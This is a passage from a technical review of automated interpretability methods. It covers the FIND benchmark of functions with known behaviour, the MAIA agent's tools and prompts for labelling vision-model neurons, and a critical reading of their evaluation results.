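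Huang and colleagues tested whether even the best explanations were accurate. They randomly chose 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on sentences containing them. To find activations that the explanation did not cover, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each passage fitted the explanation.

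The neurons fired on 64 per cent of the text that fitted their explanations, and only 50 per cent of the text that activated them fitted those explanations. One neuron that supposedly responded to four-digit years fired on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another. Any activation above zero counted, so a weak response to an unrelated word lowered the second figure as much as a strong one. Such responses do not lower the first figure, which is also low.

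The original scores did not predict these errors. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.1. Each score was based on ten passages of text, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including one, so the scoring will almost always miss the mistake.

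Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carried the information named in their explanations. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2000 is" and recorded a neuron's value. They put this value into the same neuron while the model processed "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carried the year, the model should output 2001 instead of 2024.

The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the answer in this way. They also changed groups of neurons, using tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places. Groups chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as random groups, except for some tasks with numbers. Groups chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect. This comparison shows that the explanations were a poor guide to which neurons mattered. The single-neuron result is weaker evidence, because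 GPT-2 XL may spread a concept across many neurons.

These error rates apply to one language model and one way of writing explanations, so they don't carry over to vision models. However, the scoring of vision labels has a similar weakness when people rate them only against exemplars.

### Functions with known answers

Judging a labelling method is difficult when nobody knows what the neuron does. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND* by writing more than 2,000 functions whose behaviour they knew. A system under test has black-box access, meaning it can run a function on any input and see the output, but not the code.

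| Family | Functions | Example | Possible complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | multiply by *a* and add *b* | noise, or an interval with different values |
| String | 1,000 | turn "apple" into "elppa" | two operations in sequence |
| Entities | 200 | score how closely a word relates to road transport | two unrelated concepts in one function |
| Relations | 75 | give the capital of a country | "undefined" for countries in Asia |

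The entity functions imitate neurons, and those with two concepts imitate polysemantic neurons. Schwettmann and colleagues produced the outputs by prompting Vicuna-13B, an openly available language model, to answer 1 if a word was related to the concept and 0 if not. The function's output is the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0, so it varies continuously, as a neuron's activation does. Later tests of MAIA used synthetic vision neurons that follow a similar idea.

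The functions output 0.85 on average for words that people had chosen as related to their concept, and 0.08 for words chosen for other concepts. Some were less reliable. The function for "politics" averaged only 0.51 on its related words, so even an agent that tested it carefully might have trouble identifying the intended concept.

### The first interpretability agent

Schwettmann and colleagues' Automated Interpretability Agent (AIA) is a language model that is given a prompt describing the task, along with a command for running the function it has to describe. It chooses inputs, reads the outputs and decides what to test next. When it has enough evidence, it writes a description and stops. For numeric and string functions, it also writes code that should reproduce the outputs.

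In one run, GPT-4 investigated the function for road transport. It first tested six everyday words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98. Next, in a mixed set of words, "bicycle" scored 0.41 and "airplane" almost zero. GPT-4 guessed that the concept involved transport and tried other vehicles. "Bus" scored 0.98 and "boat" almost zero, and in the final round "motorcycle" scored 0.95 and "helicopter" almost zero. GPT-4 concluded that the function responded to ground transportation vehicles. This description is close but slightly too broad, because "train" had scored only 0.13.

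Good data did not always lead to a good description. One numeric function stayed near 9.7 for low inputs and dropped to about 0.7 around *x* = 6. GPT-4 narrowed down the region and tested every whole number from −50 to 50, which gave 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then wrote that the drop happened between −6 and 0, and made the same mistake in its code.

### How the benchmark scores descriptions

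For numeric functions, the benchmark runs the agent's code *g* and compares its outputs with those of the true function *f* for inputs from −128 to 128. The error is the average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² divided by the average of *f*(*x*)², and an error below 0.1 counts as a success. For string functions, the benchmark checks whether the code gives exactly the right output on ten test inputs.

Schwettmann and colleagues score descriptions in words with a version of Vicuna they trained for the purpose. The model reads a description and three options, and picks the one that comes from the function. For the description "Greek mythology", the options might be "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU". The score is the share of ten such questions that the model gets right, and guessing would give 0.33. The researchers note that this test penalizes vague descriptions less than the exact comparison of code outputs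 does.

Both kinds of test can miss an exception. For example, a function might return the absolute value of *x* but replace outputs between 100 and 120 with the function's mean of 64. Code that ignores the exception has an error of only about 0.035, so it passes. When a relation has an exception, two of the ten questions concern it, so a description that leaves it out can still score 0.8.

### Results with different backbones

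GPT-4 performed best of the four backbones. Its code succeeded on 33 per cent of the numeric functions and 23 per cent of the string functions, compared with 12 and 13 per cent for GPT-3.5. The two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, succeeded on at most 1 per cent. On written descriptions of string functions, GPT-4 scored 0.82, GPT-3.5 scored 0.66 and both Llama models scored 0.33, the same as guessing. Llama 2 often made up outputs instead of running the function. It averaged 1.4 rounds of interaction per function, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4.

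Schwettmann and colleagues also tested whether example inputs would help. For each entity or relation function, they supplied two inputs related to it and eight unrelated ones, all from human-written lists. In one condition, the language model described the function from these examples alone, much as a one-pass method would. In another, it saw the examples and then ran its own experiments.

| Functions and condition | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-70b | Llama-2-13b |
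|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, agent alone | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Entities, examples only | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Entities, both | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Relations, agent alone | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Relations, examples only | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Relations, both | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

On entities, GPT-4 did much worse when it relied on its own experiments than when it read ten examples, and adding experiments to the examples did not help. The agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal little about a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. If none of the words scores high, the agent can't tell from the scores what to test next. On relations, GPT-4 did best with both examples and experiments, probably because it could test how the function treated different inputs.

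The examples in FIND were unusually helpful because people had picked them to fit the concept. A real neuron's exemplars come from a ranking and may share irrelevant features, such as the grass around dogs. FIND therefore shows that an agent needs a good starting point, but it hardly tests whether experiments can correct a misleading one.

### Missing exceptions

Without examples, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. It usually did worse on functions with exceptions or several parts. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the agents captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details. For example, an agent might correctly report that a function gives the capitals of countries without testing a country for which it returns "undefined".

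The trains in the invented example pose the same problem. An agent can miss an exception because it never tests the right input or because it misreads the output, as GPT-4 did with the numeric function. More experiments would help only if the agent hadn't tested the right input.

Schwettmann and colleagues regarded FIND as a test of abilities that an agent needs, not as proof that the agent can explain a real network. They suggested giving agents more tools, including tools for finding exemplars and generating new inputs.

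## MAIA's tools and experimental loop, 2024

Four FIND researchers later helped build MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which Rott Shaham and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. MAIA works much like the earlier text-only agent, in which a language model chose an input, read the output and decided what to try next. But MAIA experiments on vision models and has tools for finding a neuron's exemplars, generating test images and editing them.

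### From prompt to program

Each run begins with an application programming interface (API) specification and a task prompt. The specification describes the functions that MAIA can call, including their inputs and outputs, and gives short examples in Python. The prompt describes a task, such as labeling one neuron. MAIA's backbone, GPT-4V, is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. It reads both texts and writes a Python function that runs an experiment. A Python interpreter executes the function, and GPT-4V receives the resulting images and numbers before it writes the next function.

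MAIA writes code, an idea Rott Shaham and colleagues took from earlier systems in which text-only language models solved visual tasks by calling other models. Those systems worked in a single pass, but MAIA has to examine the results of one experiment before planning the next, so it needs a backbone that can process images directly.

For the invented dog neuron, GPT-4V might write this program:

```python
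def run_experiment(system, tools):
    prompts = ["a dog asleep on a sofa",
               "an empty lawn",
               "a city street at night"]
    images = tools.text2image(prompts)
    activations, masked_images = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked_images, prompts)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, masked_images, prompts, notes)
```

The program generates three images, runs them through the target model, gets a description of the regions that activated the neuron and saves the results. A single program can therefore compare "dog" with "grass". The earlier agent had only one command, so it could not combine operations like this.

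In outline, the whole loop is:

```
system  = System(unit, layer, model)
tools   = Tools()
history = [API specification, task prompt]

repeat:
    reply = backbone(history)
    add reply to history
    if reply contains a final label:
        return the description and label
    run the program in reply, using system and tools
    results = what the program logged
    if the activations are below the exemplar threshold:
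        add "continue experimenting" to results
    add results to history
```

The published prompt doesn't specify what happens when a program crashes or how many rounds to allow, so anyone rebuilding MAIA would also have to decide both. Several examples in the published specification would crash if copied exactly. One stores its images as `all_image` but then refers to `all_images`, and others call a tool through `self`, which does not exist inside the program.

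*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, on 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. The first attempt produced no description for about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the transformer neurons. Including repeat runs, labelling cost about $65 for the ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for the transformer neurons. At the ResNet-50 rate, labelling a layer of 2,048 neurons would cost about $1,330.

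### The functions MAIA can call

The API has two classes, or groups of functions. `System` gives access to the neuron, and `Tools` contains everything else.

| Function | Input | Output | What it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `system.neuron` | images | an activation and a masked copy of each image | the target model |
| `dataset_exemplars` | the neuron | 15 activations and masked photographs | ImageNet |
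| `text2image` | text prompts | one image per prompt | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| `edit_images` | text prompts and editing instructions | pairs of original and edited images | InstructPix2Pix |
| `describe_images` | masked images and titles | a description of each image | a new instance of GPT-4V |
| `summarize_images` | masked images | a description of what they share | a new instance of GPT-4V |
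| `log_experiment` | activations, images, titles and notes | an entry in the log | stored results |

The `System` class takes a vision model, a layer and a unit number, then loads the model and makes that one neuron available as a function. It works with any vision model and requires no training, whereas MILAN needed a captioner trained on annotated neurons.

For each image, `system.neuron` returns the highest value in the neuron's activation map. The specification describes these values as integers, probably by mistake. In the paper's tests, the average activations in one early layer of ResNet-152, a convolutional classifier, were below 1, and rounding to integers would remove most of the differences between images.

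The function also returns a copy of each image with everything except the most active region darkened. In the published examples, the cut-off is the 0.95 quantile of the activations, so the masks show more of the image than MILAN's, which used 0.99. The masks help GPT-4V detect when an image activates the neuron for an unexpected reason. For example, if a generated picture of a dog has a high activation but the visible region shows a sofa, the result should count against "dog" as the label.

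### Exemplars as a starting point

MAIA often begins with `dataset_exemplars`, although the API does not require this. The function returns the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most, with their activations and masks. Rott Shaham and colleagues released code that downloads precomputed exemplars, so a run does not have to put the set's 50,000 images through the target model first.

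GPT-4 did poorly on FIND when it had only its own guesses to start from, which suggests why the exemplar tool is useful. With exemplars, an agent starts from images known to activate the neuron and can use its experiments to find out why they do.

However, the specification overstates how representative the exemplars are. It says they cover the neuron's behaviour on a very large dataset well and are typical of its responses to real images. The exemplars are 15 images out of 50,000, taken from the extreme end of that behaviour, and for the invented neuron they would include no trains.

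The API has no function that returns lower-ranked photographs or a random sample of the dataset. MAIA can therefore discover the trains only if it proposes trains itself and generates a picture of one. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA's failure to find a behaviour does not show that the behaviour is absent.

### Generating test images

MAIA can use `text2image` to test pictures that the dataset lacks. It writes the prompts, and Stable Diffusion v1.5 generates one image for each. One example in the specification starts with a fox and a rabbit watching a film under a starry sky, then replaces the rabbit with a bear, and then the night sky with a sunrise. If only the last change lowers the activation, the neuron probably responds to something about the night sky.

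This kind of test helps with fine distinctions and with checking whether a response to one object carries over to new settings. But the image model generates each picture separately, so the fox's pose, the lighting and the composition may all change along with the rabbit. With one image per prompt, a difference of 1 or 2 in activation could come from any of these changes. MAIA can repeat a prompt to see how much the activation varies, though the task prompt does not require it.

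### Editing generated images

Editing an image can isolate a cause better than generating two separate images, because an edit should leave the rest of the picture unchanged. The paper's main text describes `edit_images` as taking an image and an instruction, but in the appendix's full specification it takes text prompts instead. The function generates an image from each prompt, then edits it with InstructPix2Pix, a model that follows written editing instructions. It returns each original with its edited version, so MAIA can compare the activations within each pair.

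For the invented neuron, MAIA might pass the prompt "a dog asleep on a sofa" with the instruction "replace the dog with a cushion". If the original image barely activates the neuron, replacing the dog can't show much.

If the appendix describes the version that MAIA used, MAIA could not edit the exemplars, the photographs known to activate the neuron strongly. To replace the dog, the grass and the fence in turn, it had to describe the photograph in a prompt and edit a generated imitation.

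This is a significant restriction because the imitation contains only what MAIA described, plus whatever Stable Diffusion added. Suppose a different neuron responds to dogs' leashes, which are small and easy to overlook in its exemplars. MAIA writes "a dog on grass", the generated dog has no leash, and the activation is low. This result shows that something is missing, but not what. Removing one object at a time from the real photograph could have identified the leash.

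A program could try to modify the exemplars with ordinary Python code, for example by cropping them. This would not be easy, because `dataset_exemplars` returns them already darkened by the mask and in a different format from the one `system.neuron` accepts.

Rott Shaham and colleagues instruct MAIA to phrase every edit as a replacement or a change of colour, because InstructPix2Pix sometimes failed to remove objects. "Replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" was more reliable than "remove the bowtie". However, MAIA must then choose what to put in the object's place. Replacing a dog with a cat tests whether the neuron distinguishes dogs from other furry animals, while using a cushion tests whether it activates without an animal. If the activation stays high with the cat, the label "dog" is too narrow, but the neuron might respond to animals, fur or eyes.

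### Descriptions from a separate model instance

An agent that has already hypothesised that a neuron detects dogs may interpret ambiguous images as dogs, a form of confirmation bias. MAIA's task prompt includes an instruction to summarise the activating images without being influenced by earlier hypotheses, but those hypotheses remain in the conversation that GPT-4V receives at every step. To limit the bias, `describe_images` and `summarize_images` send the masked images to a new instance of GPT-4V whose context includes none of the earlier experiments.

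`describe_images` describes the visible region of each image separately, and `summarize_images` looks for what a whole set has in common. The specification tells MAIA not to use `describe_images` on exemplars, without giving a reason, and shows `summarize_images` used on them instead. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA called `summarize_images` when its earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images contained complicated combinations of things.

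The second instance is not given the hypotheses, but it receives only the images that MAIA selected. If MAIA has tested only images of dogs, even an impartial description will mention only dogs. The two instances are also copies of the same model, so they are likely to misread an unusual texture in the same way.

A rebuild should also withhold the image titles from the second instance. `describe_images` takes a title for each image, and for generated images the title is the prompt. The specification suggests that the function uses the titles only to arrange the finished descriptions. If it included them in the request, a prompt such as "a dog asleep on a sofa" would reveal what the image was meant to show.

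### The experiment log

Every program must end by calling `log_experiment`, which stores the activations, images, titles and any descriptions. MAIA chooses which results to log and can use them in later experiments, but anything it does not log is lost. Rott Shaham and colleagues suggest logging, for example, results that clearly support or refute a hypothesis.

Letting an agent choose its own evidence could make confirmation bias worse. MAIA has some protection against this because GPT-4V writes the logging command before the experiment runs, when the activations aren't yet available. But it could still write a program that saves only images above a certain activation. Logging every image automatically would be safer, though it would give GPT-4V a longer history to process.

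Once `dataset_exemplars` has set an activation threshold, the log also includes an instruction to continue experimenting if the new activations are below it. The specification does not include a method for calculating the threshold. The instruction makes sense when MAIA has misunderstood the exemplars. For example, if a neuron's exemplars have activations around 10 and MAIA's generated images reach only 2, the images probably lack whatever the neuron responds to.

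But low activations can have causes other than a wrong hypothesis. Generated pictures may activate a neuron less than photographs do, or the neuron may have a second, weaker response that belongs in its label.

### What the task prompt asks for

The labelling prompt instructs MAIA to describe the visual concepts that "maximally activate" a neuron and to use a variety of tools. It also states that a neuron may respond to something very specific, something general or several unrelated things. After the first results, MAIA writes a numbered list of hypotheses, which can include combinations such as "dogs OR cars OR birds" and different explanations for the same images. It then tests all the hypotheses, updates the list and repeats.

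MAIA's final answer has two parts, a longer description and a short label. Rott Shaham and colleagues give "grass surrounding animals" and "wheels on cars" as examples of suitable labels. If a neuron responds to several distinct concepts, MAIA should join them with OR in the description and give each its own label.

Some other instructions make those concepts harder to find. MAIA is supposed to change its hypotheses only when an experiment produces higher activations than earlier ones. Its description should also be "selective", and in the prompt's example, "dogs running on the grass" is a better description than "dog".

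Suppose the invented neuron's exemplars all have activations above 9, and the log's threshold is set there. An image of a dog on a sofa reaches 7.6. This is strong evidence that the neuron does not need grass, but 7.6 is lower than the exemplars' activations, so MAIA could not revise "dogs on grass" if it followed the prompt literally. Under the log's threshold, it would also have to continue. If MAIA then tested a train and got 5.9, the same rule would count against adding trains to the label, even though 5.9 is far above the 0.4 for the control images.

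The rule is meant to keep MAIA from replacing a good hypothesis with one based on a weak response. A label for what activates a neuron most does not have to cover everything that activates it a little. But the prompt also instructs MAIA to test general and specific hypotheses and to disprove the wrong ones, which would be impossible if low activations never counted. The prompt sets no priority between these instructions, so GPT-4V has to reconcile them. A clearer rule would compare each activation with a baseline from a set of control images and require the label to explain any response well above it.

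### When a run stops

The prompt instructs MAIA to continue until it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses, and to answer only once several experiments have made it confident. The prompt does not set a minimum number of experiments, require control images, or define how large a difference in activation has to be. Apart from the reminder in the log, the decision to stop depends on GPT-4V's judgement.

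An agent that isn't tied to a fixed sequence of tests can finish quickly with a neuron that clearly responds to tennis balls and spend longer on one with no obvious theme. Eight interpretability researchers using the same tools also spent longer on some neurons than others, with a median of seven interactions per neuron and up to 39 for the hardest.

MAIA ends its run once it is confident in an answer, even if the answer is wrong. Rott Shaham and colleagues saw it sometimes stop after a single strongly activating image and write a label that fitted only that image. The exemplar threshold would not prevent this, because a single image that activates the neuron more strongly than the exemplars meets the threshold.

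### A neuron that responds to bow ties

MIT CSAIL describes one run in which MAIA first retrieved exemplars showing people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as explanations. All three fitted the exemplars, because people in formal dress usually have a visible face as well as a tie.

MAIA then generated and edited images to test the explanations individually. In one experiment, it added a bow tie to a picture of a face. The paper also mentions tests with a bow tie on a pet and on a child, apparently for the same neuron. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

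| Test image | If it responds to expressions | If it responds to chins | If it responds to neckties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face without a tie | high | high | low |
| The same face with a bow tie | high | high | high |
| A pet wearing a bow tie | low | low | high |

Adding the bow tie raised the activation. The expression and the chin were already in the image, so neither is likely to explain the increase. The edit therefore gave MAIA a reason to favour neckties over its other two hypotheses, which the exemplars alone could not have given.

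However, the edit does not show whether the neuron needs a face next to the tie. The picture of the pet helps to answer that question. MAIA would also have to test a long tie, to choose between "neckties" and "bow ties", and a bare collar, in case the editing model had added one along with the bow tie. If the neuron responded weakly to the long tie and the collar but strongly to the pet's bow tie, "bow ties" would be the best label.

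Rott Shaham and colleagues say on the project page that they chose the published excerpts to show individual tools, and that MAIA often runs many more experiments before reaching a conclusion.

### Using the same tools for other questions

MAIA can take on a different task with a new prompt and little change to its tools. For example, Rott Shaham and colleagues asked it to examine neurons in a classifier for four dog breeds, trained on pictures in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background. MAIA had to decide whether each neuron was "selective" (responding to a single breed in any setting) or "spurious".

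This prompt has much stricter criteria than the one for labels. MAIA must call a neuron spurious if it responds to a second breed, even if that response is weaker than the response to the first. The neuron counts as active whenever the function highlights a region of the image, so MAIA doesn't have to judge whether an activation is high enough. If MAIA is unsure, it should answer "spurious". It must also avoid close-ups and pictures of people, since the classifier was trained only on images of full-body dogs in five kinds of landscape and might respond unpredictably to anything else.

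Under criteria like these, the invented neuron's response to trains would count against the label "dog". But the prompt still includes an instruction, probably carried over from the labelling prompt, to update a hypothesis only after higher activations. This conflicts with counting weaker responses.

For a third task, `System` returns a classifier's probability for a class such as "labrador" instead of a hidden neuron's activation. MAIA then looks for pictures that belong to the class but get a low probability, or for signs that the classifier scores only some members of the class highly. This reverses the aim of the labelling prompt, because low activations are the main result.

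Researchers have since used the same general design outside vision. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studies an agent that investigates circuits in a language model, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. Its tools include `attention_pattern`, which shows which words a component draws on, and `activation_patching`, which replaces a component's value to see how the output changes. MAIA instead experiments on neurons by generating and editing input images, without changing values inside the model.

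## MAIA's test results and observed failures, 2024

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA's labels for real neurons by checking how well they predicted activations on new images. They also tested MAIA on synthetic neurons built to respond to known concepts, and used it to choose which neurons a dog-breed classifier should rely on. MAIA did better than MILAN, the captioner from 2022, in every test. But unlike MILAN, MAIA can run experiments, and it also has a far stronger backbone model, GPT-4V. Only some of the tests help to separate the effects of these two advantages.

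### Predicting activations on new images

For the main test, the researchers picked 100 neurons at random from each of three models: ResNet-152, the vision transformer DINO, and CLIP's image network, a version of ResNet-50. The sample covered early and late layers, with more neurons from the later ones, where neurons are more often interpretable. MAIA and MILAN labelled every neuron. Eight human experts, who had MAIA's tools and task prompt, labelled a quarter of them, with one expert per neuron.

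The test checks each label on new images in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each label and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly, and seven for control images. For the label "intricate masks", these might include "a Venetian mask" and "a red bus".
2. The prompts for all the labels go into one pool, which holds 42 when MAIA, MILAN and an expert have all labelled the neuron.
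3. Another instance of GPT-4, the selector, takes each label in turn and picks the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3, a text-to-image model from OpenAI, generates the images, and the target model returns the neuron's activation on each.

Pooling the prompts can expose an incomplete label. Suppose three methods label the invented neuron from earlier sections "dogs on grass", "dog" and "dog or train". The pool then contains three prompts for trains, all written for the last label. For the other two labels, the selector may pick trains as control images because they are unrelated to dogs. The table assumes it picks two.

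| Label (invented data) | Matched images | Mean | Control images | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on grass | 7 dogs on grass | 8.2 | 2 trains, 5 others | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Dog | 3 dogs on grass, 4 indoors | 7.9 | 2 trains, 5 others | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Dog or train | 4 dogs indoors, 3 trains | 6.9 | 7 others | 0.4 | 6.5 |

The complete label has the largest difference because the trains raise the control average for labels that omit them. If the test had used only the prompts written for each label, omitting the trains would not have lowered a label's score.

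The penalty depends partly on which images the selector happens to pick. If it picks one train instead of two, the differences for "dogs on grass" and "dog" rise to 7.0 and 6.7, and both exceed the difference for the complete label, "dog or train". The complete label also has the lowest mean on its matched images, because trains activate the neuron less than dogs do. Rott Shaham and colleagues base their main comparison on the matched images, so that comparison can favour a narrow label over a complete one.

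If none of the labels mentions trains, the pool will contain a train only by chance, and the neuron's response to trains is unlikely to affect any method's score. The test therefore mainly ranks the methods against each other. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the test is informative only if the labels lead to relevant prompts. A label could score higher than the others even if all of them miss the same thing.

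### Results in early and late layers

An appendix to the preprint gives the average activations. In each cell below, the first number is for matched images and the second for control images.

| Target model | Experts | MAIA | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.15 / 1.34 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 2.99 / 1.42 |
| DINO | 1.97 / −0.23 | 1.93 / 0.54 | 1.03 / −0.32 |
| CLIP | 3.29 / 1.89 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 2.79 / 1.74 |

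On matched images, MAIA's labels beat MILAN's in all three models. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe MAIA as often on par with the experts. That fits the CLIP results, but in ResNet-152 the experts led MAIA by 0.65, more than MAIA's lead of 0.51 over MILAN. The comparison with the experts is rough because MAIA's averages cover 100 neurons per model and the experts' only about 25.

The DINO averages look wrong. They do not match the results for individual layers, which the same appendix lists:

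| Layer | Neurons | Experts | MAIA | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, conv. 1 | 10 | 7.83 / 3.16 | 7.28 / 3.53 | 7.23 / 3.38 |
| ResNet-152, res. 1 | 15 | 0.46 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.73 |
| ResNet-152, res. 2 | 20 | 0.83 / 0.95 | 1.02 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.92 |
| ResNet-152, res. 3 | 25 | 2.59 / 0.58 | 1.28 / 0.70 | 1.28 / 0.72 |
| ResNet-152, res. 4 | 30 | 7.89 / 1.99 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 5.41 / 2.04 |
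| DINO, MLP 1 | 5 | 0.63 / 0.34 | 1.19 / 0.74 | 1.10 / 0.94 |
| DINO, MLP 3 | 5 | 0.55 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.96 |
| DINO, MLP 5 | 20 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.33 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 1.01 |
| DINO, MLP 7 | 20 | 2.58 / 0.54 | 1.67 / 0.82 | 1.42 / 0.77 |
| DINO, MLP 9 | 25 | 8.64 / −1.06 | 6.31 / −0.81 | 3.50 / −1.15 |
| DINO, MLP 11 | 25 | −0.61 / −2.49 | −1.41 / −1.84 | −1.56 / −1.94 |
| CLIP, res. 1 | 10 | 1.65 / 2.15 | 2.10 / 2.07 | 1.92 / 2.16 |
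| CLIP, res. 2 | 20 | 2.22 / 2.81 | 2.78 / 2.39 | 2.54 / 2.46 |
| CLIP, res. 3 | 30 | 2.41 / 1.96 | 2.27 / 1.70 | 2.24 / 1.70 |
| CLIP, res. 4 | 40 | 4.92 / 1.29 | 4.90 / 1.39 | 3.56 / 1.30 |

Weighting each DINO layer by its number of neurons gives MAIA an average of −0.22 on control images instead of 0.54, and the experts an average of about 2.75 on matched images instead of 1.97. If the layer results are the correct ones, the experts were well ahead of MAIA on DINO too.

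Most of MAIA's lead over MILAN comes from one late layer or group of layers in each model. The last group of layers in ResNet-152 accounts for about 99 per cent of the difference on matched images, and the last group in CLIP for 88 per cent. In DINO, the ninth layer accounts for 78 per cent. This is partly because activations are larger in these layers, so they dominate an average of raw values. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still outperformed MILAN when they converted activations to percentiles, which should reduce this effect.

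In many early layers, none of the three methods' labels predicted much about what activated the neurons. In five layers, all early, images matching the experts' labels activated the neurons less than the control images did. The labels may have been wrong, or images generated from text may be a poor way to test them. Early neurons often respond to simple patterns such as edges or colours, which occur in almost any picture, and a written prompt controls the objects in an image much better than its edges. In the first layer of ResNet-152, however, matching images produced at least twice the average activation of control images for all three methods.

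The experts' results for single layers are unreliable. The experts labeled about a quarter of the tested neurons, and only five were tested in each of DINO's first and third layers, so their average for each of those layers probably describes one neuron.

### Synthetic neurons with known labels

Ranking labels does not show whether the best one is correct. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe this as a familiar problem in interpretability, because no one knows the correct explanation of a real neuron. They therefore built 85 synthetic neurons, following the approach of FIND, the 2023 benchmark of functions with known behaviour.

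A synthetic neuron combines two existing models. Grounded DINO, a detector unrelated to the target model DINO, takes a written concept and draws boxes around matching objects. SAM, a segmentation model, then traces the object in each box. The program discards weak matches, enlarges the outlines slightly to look like a real neuron's mask, and returns the detector's confidence as the activation. The neuron's exemplars are the 15 images with the highest activations in CC3M, a collection of captioned web images.

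The synthetic neurons' concepts come from the human annotations behind MILAN. About half of the neurons respond to a single concept, such as "stripes" or "tail". Others simulate polysemantic neurons by responding to either of two concepts, such as "dog OR car" or "truck OR train". The rest are conditional. One responds to a dog only if the image also contains a leash, and another responds to grass only if the image also contains a dog. The grass neuron resembles a real neuron in a scene classifier that activates on grass near animals.

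MAIA investigated these neurons with its usual tools and prompt, and the experts again labelled a quarter of them. For each comparison, ten crowd workers then chose which of two descriptions better matched the true label. For "tail", the descriptions might be "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals".

| Comparison | Share of trials won by the first |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | 0.73 |
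| MAIA against experts | 0.53 |
| Experts against MILAN | 0.83 |

Rott Shaham and colleagues read the 0.53 as a slight preference for MAIA over the experts, but it is probably no different from a tie. If ten workers compared labels for about 21 neurons, there were roughly 210 trials, and an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.46 to 0.60. The paper gives an interval of only ±0.001, which is far too narrow for that many trials. MAIA's lead over MILAN is much larger than the sampling uncertainty.

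The workers' task was also easier than checking whether a label is correct. They had to choose one of two descriptions even if both were wrong, so a win rate of 0.73 does not mean that 73 per cent of MAIA's labels were accurate. If the true label were "dog OR car", a worker might reasonably prefer "dogs" to "animals and round objects", although "dogs" omits half of what the neuron responds to.

In a separate test, the researchers applied the method with pooled prompts to the synthetic neurons. MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's and about as well as the experts'.

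Real neurons are harder to label than these synthetic ones. The researchers used only simple concepts that the detector and SAM could find reliably, so every concept has a short name. This excludes neurons that detect edges and neurons that respond to a shape shared by different objects, such as the spokes of a bicycle wheel and the petals of a flower.

The either-or neurons also differ from real ones in how they combine concepts. When both concepts are present, the program returns the mean of their activations. If the detector gives 0.8 for a dog and 0.4 for a car, the dog alone produces 0.8 but the two together produce 0.6, so an agent might wrongly conclude that the car suppresses the neuron. Both concepts also go through the same detector, and nothing makes one consistently weaker. These neurons therefore do not recreate the train problem, in which the second response is too weak to appear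 among the exemplars.

### Exemplars alone and other image generators

To find out which tools mattered, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA without generated images, then without exemplars. A third version generated images with DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion v1.5. They ran these tests on the quarter of the neurons that the experts had labelled, and scored the resulting labels with the predictive test.

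Neither restricted version matched the full system's average, though both still worked reasonably well. The researchers concluded that MAIA does best when it starts from exemplars and then runs tests on synthetic images. This agrees with the results from FIND.

The preprint's table labels each version only by its image source, so it is unclear whether the versions with generated images also had exemplars. In each cell, the first number is again for matched images and the second for control images.

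| Target model | ImageNet | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |
| CLIP | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

This test shows the value of experiments better than the comparison with MILAN does, because GPT-4V wrote the labels in every version. In CLIP, the difference between matched and control images was 0.44 with ImageNet exemplars and 1.87 with Stable Diffusion. In ResNet-152, the differences were 1.99 and 2.23, so generated images added little in that model. Each figure comes from about 25 neurons, so a few with large activations could change it considerably.

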